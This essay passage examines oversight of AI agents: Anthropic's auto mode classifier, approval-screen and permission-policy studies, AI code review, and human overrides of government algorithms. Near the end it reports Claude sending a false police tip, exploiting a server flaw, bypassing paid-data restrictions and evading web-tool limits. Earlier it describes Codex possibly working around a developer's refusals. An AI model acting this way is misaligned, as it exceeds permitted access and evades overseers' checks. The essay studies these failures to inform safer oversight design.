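The experiment may overstate the gap of 75 percentage points, though it seems unlikely to have the direction wrong. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify a change to it. The testers were not protecting their own code or data, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", and an automated check should handle those better than borderline cases.

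More fundamentally, Anthropic does not report the rate at which each side wrongly blocked safe commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Blanket refusal is unlikely to explain the results, because an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of safe actions and developers in ordinary use reject only 3% of prompts of any kind. Neither figure comes from the same commands, though, so the experiment does not show how many safe commands each side blocked for every dangerous one it caught.

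Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is closer to real work but harder to interpret, partly because users chose their own mode. Also, if the safety systems flagged more trivial events in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ even with equal amounts of harm.

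In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on a software developer's blog, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe. But Willison points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and calls for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

### The check that replaced the prompt

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The check can stop an action before it runs, unlike an automated reviewer that can only comment.

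According to Anthropic, most actions never reach the check. The harness immediately allows reading, searching and anything covered by the user's narrower rules. It also allows changes to files inside the project, because the developer can review them later in version history. The broad rules that many users had written, such as allowing any Python program, don't apply while auto mode is on. A second language model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

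This second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot cause a bad decision by, for example, claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of earlier actions. If the agent tries to cancel a job, the second model may therefore lack the information to determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

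The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
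|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more overeager actions through. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it is based on about nine actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then overwrites the code's shared history, which the user did not mention, and the check treats the request as permission. Avoiding this kind of error depends on inferring what the user meant, so better detection of destructive commands would not fix it.

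When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt by the agent, and nobody has to read anything. This matters because most of the blocks may well be false. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the rest. It would make about nine correct blocks and 40 false ones, a positive predictive value of 18%. That is close to the 15% for the hypothetical drug alert described earlier, but here there is no doctor who would learn to dismiss the warnings.

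An agent may still get around a block. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and the developer believed it had found another way to take the refused actions. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent has chosen a safer alternative or a workaround.

If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code switches from auto mode to manual approval, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. An agent that reaches either limit much sooner is probably either doing a task that the check repeatedly blocks by mistake or persistently attempting something risky. The developer therefore has more reason to be suspicious than after a routine prompt, although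 Anthropic has not reported how well people answer at that point.

By August 2026, auto mode's check also had a category of actions it is never supposed to approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the rule is nearly a hard stop.

### Four screens for the same request

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw the text of a command, so a more informative prompt might have helped them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps when a request looks harmless on its own. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent builds a report from the full invoice data, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and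 the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the report was built from the full data.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
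| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the fourth screen listed raw invoice rows as the attachment's source and the auditor as its recipient. It did not indicate whether this was allowed. People could compare this information with the user's original instruction at the top and open the supporting log entries.

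Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 when the fourth arranged the same facts around the outcome. The second drop is uncertain. It was 7.9 points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several steps, the fourth screen and the log each had seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

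These people approved fewer unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did, even with the plainest screen, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe. At work, nearly all requests are safe, and people who expect to say yes would probably approve more of the unsafe ones. The better screens also took about twice as long as the plainest one. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take about 1 hour 50 minutes. Such a screen suits a few important decisions, but few developers would put up with it for every command.

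The software behind the fourth screen could also block actions without consulting anyone. In 120 test runs that tempted an agent to break the user's instructions, the agent did so 52 times without the block and six times with it. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120. The software had a complete record of the agent's steps in this test. When part of the record was missing, the block stopped many more legitimate tasks.

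### Rules that people write in advance

Instead of answering prompts, people could decide once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

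One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

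| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than those who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

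The rules had so little effect because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which meant they still had to decide during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even for private data, where "never" would have stopped every unwanted action without affecting the task, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They could not know this in advance, and "ask" may have seemed the cautious choice.

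It is less clear why people approved more when they had written the rules themselves. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Everyone in the third group who was asked to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the person might want it. The study also covered only one simulated day with nothing at stake, and some of the rules group joined in a later round of recruitment, although the result was similar without them.

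In the second group, the model referred every overreaching action to the person, and people approved 46% of them. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter. An automated check that filters out routine prompts saves time, but it can't improve the decision if the person approves the overreaching actions it flags.

### Actions worth interrupting someone for

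These results weakly support asking users to approve every command, and more strongly support asking about a few. Wang and colleagues argue that software cannot replace people in approving actions, because only the user knows what the user wants. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify what the agent may change along the way, and no model can recover a preference the user never expressed. They also point out that none of the 21 products they studied relied on software to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. Auto mode does essentially that and is now a default, so industry practice supports their argument less than it did.

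Their argument about intent is stronger. Most of the early check's misses were errors about consent, which the user can settle. If an agent is about to overwrite a shared history, the user can answer "did you mean this?" from knowledge that the check lacks. Yet the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. This may be because the work was not theirs, so they had no intentions of their own to compare with the command.

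Whether a prompt is worth showing also depends on the stakes. Herley's condition for security advice can be adapted to prompts. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the chance that the person catches it, and H the harm. A prompt is worth reading if

p × c × H > the time it takes.

If a routine command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing an hour's work, and people catch 14% of harmful commands, an approval prompt saves half a second on average, far less than it takes to read. For a change to a live database with a 1 in 100 chance of losing 500 hours of work, the same catch rate saves 42 minutes per prompt. Even if an automated check has already stopped 89% of the harmful changes and people catch only 5% of the rest, the prompt saves about 100 seconds, three times as long as a decision took on the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The probabilities are invented,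 but they show that asking a poor reviewer can still be worthwhile when a mistake would lose a great deal of work.

Irreversible actions seem rare enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. However, Claude made these judgments from limited information, and some reversible actions can still do serious damage before anyone notices.

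Making prompts rare would not be enough on its own, since testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Each prompt would also have to show what the action will do and how that relates to the user's request, as the fourth approval screen did. None of these studies tested such a screen on rare dangerous actions in people's own work, which is where it would have to succeed.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Developers also want less to review. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the responses called for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of their actions, or a way to undo them. Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For example, an agent without the password for the live database cannot delete it, even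 if the user is too tired to review its actions carefully. This approach follows engineers' long-standing preference for removing a hazard over warning about it.

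## Reviewers who cannot stop the action

A developer who answers an approval prompt can refuse, even if few do. Many reviewers have no such power. A program may comment on a proposed code change, or an analyst may read an agent's log the next morning, but the work goes ahead unless somebody else acts on what they find.

Review-only oversight takes two forms, which tend to fail at different points. In the first, an automated reviewer warns a person who is free to proceed, such as a developer about to add code to a product, and the result depends on how that person responds. In the second, a person watches an automated system but cannot halt it. Even a watcher who takes every warning seriously can prevent harm only if the warning reaches someone with the authority to act before the harm occurs.

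### The same bug report at two different times

Software companies used automated reviewers long before language models. Static analysis tools, for example, search code for likely bugs without running it. In 2018, Google engineers described how hard it had been to get colleagues to act on these tools' findings. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%.

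Google later moved such findings into code review, where a colleague examines a change before it joins the shared code. Its system, Tricorder, posts each finding as a comment beside the code, with a button for marking it "not useful". Google calls a finding an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the finding is correct. Each checker has to keep its rate of effective false positives below about 10%. In early 2018, human reviewers asked developers to fix a Tricorder finding more than 5,000 times a day, and people clicked "not useful" about 250 times a day. These counts make the tool look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out everyone who ignored a comment without clicking the button.

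Facebook at first ran its analyser, Infer, every night on all its Android code. The team picked 20 to 30 of the bugs it found and assigned them to suitable developers, who fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. Facebook then ran the same analyser on each new change and posted the results during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the bugs reported.

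The team explained that a developer in the middle of a change already has the code in mind, and that the comment automatically reaches the right person. The bugs may also have differed, since a fault in old code has often been there for months without causing trouble. When Google surveyed its developers, they judged 74% of the issues flagged while compiling new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. Even so, Infer had no more power to stop anyone in the second arrangement than in the first, so an advisory reviewer can apparently become useful just by commenting while the work is still open.

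### How often AI review comments lead to a change

Language models have made automated comments much more common, and researchers have measured how developers respond in several ways. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compares four AI tools with human reviewers in the same 51 projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. OpenAI published figures for its own reviewer, which *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counts the comment threads that developers marked as resolved, and *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review agent. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives an estimate for AutoCommenter, a Google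 tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines.

| Reviewer | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, in 51 projects | Comments that led to a code change | 60% |
| Four older AI tools, same projects | Comments that led to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
| AutoCommenter | Comments resolved (estimate) | About 40% |
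| Copilot | Threads marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Threads marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | Threads marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| CodeRabbit | Comments accepted, among those with a reply | 36.4% |

The older tools did badly partly because many of their comments, including about 40% of those from the most widely used tool, contained no specific suggestion. Tools that commented on a particular block of changed lines prompted changes more often (6.5% to 19.2%) than tools that commented on a whole file (0.9% to 4.2%), where the developer had to work out which lines the comment referred to.

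OpenAI's figure is close to the one for human reviewers, although the two come from different projects. Trębacz and colleagues attribute developers' trust to a deliberate choice to make fewer, more reliable comments, at the price of missing some bugs. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm) > 0,

where each C is a benefit or cost to the developer. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worthwhile if it has at least a 22% chance of being correct. If the flaw would cost only five minutes later, the comment gains nothing even if it is always correct. This is close to Herley's condition for security advice, with an added penalty for false alarms.

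The response also depends on who wrote the code. OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written code. The comments on Codex's code may have been less accurate, or people may have taken less care over code they had not written. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so OpenAI compares these rates to check that the reviewer has not become lenient towards its own work. The comparison can't reveal bugs that the model misses in both roles.

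### What a closed thread leaves out

The highest figures in the table come from threads that were marked as resolved on GitHub, which a developer can do with one click. A developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything, or fix the bug and forget to mark it. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional or that the current behaviour was correct.

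Even a real fix can be incomplete or temporary. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less. One fix rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later fix rejects both, but a change elsewhere in the program then lets zero through again, and the review thread can stay closed through all of these changes.

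Alenezi tested this on artificial revision histories. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once the commented line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. (Copilot's figure is the same by coincidence.) Artificial histories can't establish how often this happens in real projects, but the result shows that a reviewer may need to check the code again even after the problem it commented on appears to be fixed.

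Developers leave most of CodeRabbit's comments unanswered, which makes it hard to know how many they accept. Lin and colleagues analysed 31,073 comments that had received a reply, out of 332,693. Developers accepted 36.4% of those, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. The accepted comments make up only 3.4% of the total, but the share would be 94% if developers had silently accepted every comment without a reply. The acceptance rate for the whole tool could be anywhere in that range, so it can't be assumed to be 36%.

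Developers are also often right to reject comments. Many of the rejected comments were false positives, raised something the developer had already handled, or concerned matters outside the change. Developers can ignore such comments when the reviewer can only advise, which is one of the main arguments for not giving it a veto.

### Comments compared with checks that block

The same platforms can turn comments into blocks. A GitHub project can block a merge until every review thread is marked as resolved, which is a soft stop if the author can resolve the threads alone. The project can also require a second person's approval, which is a hard stop for the author. GitHub's push protection blocks uploads that contain recognisable passwords or access keys. Developers can normally bypass it by giving a reason, but an organisation can require a designated reviewer to agree first.

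Google sets stricter requirements for checks that stop code from compiling. They must concern correctness rather than style, be easy to fix, and produce essentially no effective false positives. Google does not show weaker findings as compiler warnings, because its developers tended to ignore such warnings. OpenAI also uses both advisory and blocking review. Its code reviewer only comments. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that can approve or deny an action that crosses the boundary of a coding agent's restricted workspace. Developers can still revise code after a comment, but an action outside the workspace may be impossible to undo.

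None of these figures comes from a trial that showed the same findings to some developers as comments and to others as blocks. The hypothetical hospital with 10,000 drug orders can still illustrate how much the difference could matter. Its software flags 90 of the 100 dangerous orders and 495 safe ones. In one assumed case, the alerts are advisory and doctors heed 30% of those about dangerous orders. In the other, the software blocks flagged orders and doctors override 10% of the correct blocks.

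| | Advice | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders stopped | 27 | 81 |
| Dangerous orders that go through, including the 10 not flagged | 73 | 19 |
| Safe orders held until someone releases them | 0 | 495 |

The block stops 54 more dangerous orders but also holds up 495 safe ones, about nine for each extra dangerous order stopped. If a doctor can release an order in a minute, releasing the safe ones takes about eight hours in total, or nine minutes per extra dangerous order stopped. If each release takes a ten-minute phone call, that time rises to about an hour and a half. The block may still be worthwhile, unless some of the 495 patients cannot wait.

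With advisory alerts, doctors still have to read the 495 false ones, and if they heed 30% of those too, they will cancel about 149 safe orders. The assumption that doctors override only 10% of correct blocks is generous to blocking. If the block worked only as well as the near hard stop in Philadelphia, where 57% of responses were as desired, it would stop about 51 dangerous orders instead of 81.

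The example also suggests why OpenAI was willing to miss some bugs. A more cautious detector might flag only 60 of the dangerous orders and 30 safe ones. If doctors trusted it enough to heed 53% of its correct alerts, it would stop about 32 dangerous orders, more than the 27 that the more sensitive detector stops when it can only advise. If both detectors could block orders and doctors overrode 10% of the correct blocks, the cautious one would stop only 54 dangerous orders, compared with 81 for the more sensitive one. Better accuracy can make up for an advisory reviewer's lower sensitivity because people heed more of its warnings. A blocking reviewer has less to gain from this because its effect depends less on whether people believe it.

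### Officials who may overrule a computer

People who review an automated system's recommendations often have a formal right to disagree. Officials who can overrule an algorithm have more power than reviewers who can only comment, so their record indicates whether the power to overrule is enough for effective oversight.

In 2014, Polish labour offices began using a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help a person could receive. Officials could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They had little time, worried about having to justify a change to their superiors, and tended to regard the computer as objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended the scheme the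 following year.

If even 10% of the profiles were wrong, officials corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, however well they chose their overrides.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved very differently. Since 2016, a program there has scored calls to the child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20, according to the predicted risk that a child will later be removed from home. Staff decide whether to investigate, and the Associated Press reported in 2022 that they disagreed with its scores about a third of the time.

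Some of this disagreement was well judged. For a time, a technical fault made the program display wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the program alone would have produced a 20% gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. This shows that the staff were doing more than approving the score, though it does not prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

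Staff in both Allegheny and Poland had the legal right to overrule the computer, but Allegheny's staff did so often and Polish officials almost never did. The difference probably has several causes. Allegheny's staff heard the caller's allegations, which gave them evidence that the score did not reflect, and disagreeing with the score was a normal part of their job. A Polish official who disagreed had to spend scarce time and take a personal risk.

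### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments rely too heavily on people to oversee their algorithms. He examined 41 policies that require this oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement.

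Green objects, first on empirical grounds, that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and seldom reliably improve on the algorithm. The second objection is about accountability. If a policy assumes that an official will catch errors, an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official, and later blame the official for the algorithm's mistakes. Human oversight can then make the public less safe by allowing a system that nobody would have accepted on its own.

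Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

People in Allegheny County did notice some errors, which is a problem for the strongest version of the empirical objection. It is less of a problem for the proposal, because the county's record is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. Poland's override rate could have served as a warning under the same rule.

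Other scholars accept that overseers are unreliable but think that better institutions can help. Johann Laux distinguishes oversight in which a decision cannot take effect without a person from oversight in which a person corrects the decision afterwards. Laux recommends building distrust of overseers into the system, for instance by having several people decide together and requiring them to give reasons. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. By that standard, even an attentive reviewer is ineffective without a veto or a way to reach someone who has one, because the reviewer lacks enough power over the system.

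People who oversee AI agents may also get worse at it over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising capable automation wears down the skills supervision requires, because people practise the work less and lose track of what the system is doing. They recommend interfaces that help people regain an understanding of the situation, rotation of overseers, and practice at the underlying task. Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, so the size of the effect on people who watch agents for months is still uncertain. If they are right, an overseer who passes a test on the first day may fail it a year later.

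### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight to go beyond comments for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or to decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

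Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An analyst who can only write a report would not meet these requirements alone, but the organisation could comply by giving someone else the power to stop the system.

The EU AI Act does not generally require a high-risk system to wait for approval before it acts. A system that acts unless the person watching it presses a stop button would satisfy much of Article 14, even though errors get through when that person is inattentive. The rule is stricter for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other bodily traits. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A general-purpose coding agent usually doesn't count as high-risk unless someone uses it for a purpose the Act lists.

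Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so when an organisation must comply depends on the amending legislation.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it. A stop button also helps only if the overseer knows in time that something needs to be stopped.

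### A false tip and 81 days

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. As part of a test, it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a site about unsolved murders, filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have seen someone near the scene. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

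The tip did little damage because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, a safeguard Anthropic had no part in. Without that safeguard, detectives might have spent time on the tip, or a grieving family might have heard of a new witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

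The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

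Late detection still caused problems. Nobody could withdraw the tip before it arrived, and an agent that repeated such a mistake once an hour would have made it more than 1,900 times in 81 days. Anthropic eventually turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. If a monitor had raised the alarm within minutes, the company might have been able to suspend only one test.

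Being able to block the tip would not have been enough on its own. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A check that only enforced those rules might have let the tip through. To stop it, a reviewer would have had to recognise that an invented statement to the police was harmful.

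Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a faster safeguard that the company had already added for a different danger. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over the transcripts of recent evaluations once the evaluations had finished. These monitors can find patterns that the classifier missed, but too late to prevent the actions.

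### When review without a veto can work

For a warning without a veto to prevent harm, someone able to act must receive it before the harm becomes irreversible. If T is the time between the action and irreversible harm, then

t(notice) + t(reach) + t(act) < T,

where the three terms are the time the reviewer takes to notice the problem, to reach someone with authority, and for that person to undo or stop the action. That person must also choose to act. In the hospital example, if only half of the alerts reached the doctor before the patient took the drug, advice would stop 13 or 14 dangerous orders instead of 27.

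Together with the evidence on how people respond, this gives five conditions under which comments are most likely to be enough.

| Condition | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone can undo the action | Inferred |
| The warning leaves time to act | Direct for comments on code, inferred for agents |
| Warnings are few and accurate | Direct in laboratories, less certain in hospitals, simulated for agents |
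| Someone has to answer | Direct evidence from hospitals is discouraging |
| Unanswered warnings go to a person who can stop the action | Partly direct from hospitals, inferred for agents |

Reversibility matters because it makes T longer. A developer can restore an old version of a file weeks after an agent has changed it, so a reviewer who reads the log the next day can still help. An email to a customer has a T of a few seconds. If a reviewer checks the log every hour and needs another 15 minutes to get the agent stopped, a warning takes 45 minutes on average to have an effect. That is soon enough to stop a software release planned for tomorrow, but far too late to stop the email.

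Facebook's experience is the best direct evidence on timing, but it concerns people's willingness to fix a bug, not their ability to prevent harm. A developer who gets a comment during code review has a reason to act and time to do so, because the change has not yet reached users. Someone supervising an agent as it works may lack both the reason and the time.

The laboratory studies of alarms show that people respond more to accurate warnings, and the tiered alerts in Boston suggest that fewer interruptions also help. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer of agents' actions who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones went through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones went through. Because the simulation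 assumes that reviewers tire, it shows only that extra warnings could do harm. It also overestimates how reliable fresh reviewers are, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved early in their sessions.

Requiring people to answer a warning may not make it more effective. The soft stop for painkillers in Philadelphia required an answer and had no measurable benefit, and doctors in Boston often promised to monitor a patient and then did not. An answer may still be useful as a record that a particular person received the warning, especially if someone later checks whether that person did what they promised. For the review to remain advisory, the action must not wait for the answer. Instead, the person has a deadline to reply, and missing it triggers the next step.

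That next step should be a person who can stop the action. In the Philadelphia antibiotic trial, pharmacists' calls after the order achieved far less than the near hard stop, and at Westchester a physician's requests to cancel tests did not change the infection measure. Both cases suggest that adding another adviser who also lacks authority achieves little. Neither hospital tested escalation to someone who could cancel the order, so its benefit is an inference.

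Escalation also takes up the recipient's time. If a pharmacist who can cancel orders spent five minutes on each of the hospital's 585 flagged orders, the work would take nearly 49 hours. The 90 flags from the more cautious detector would take seven and a half hours, but 40 dangerous orders would never reach the pharmacist.
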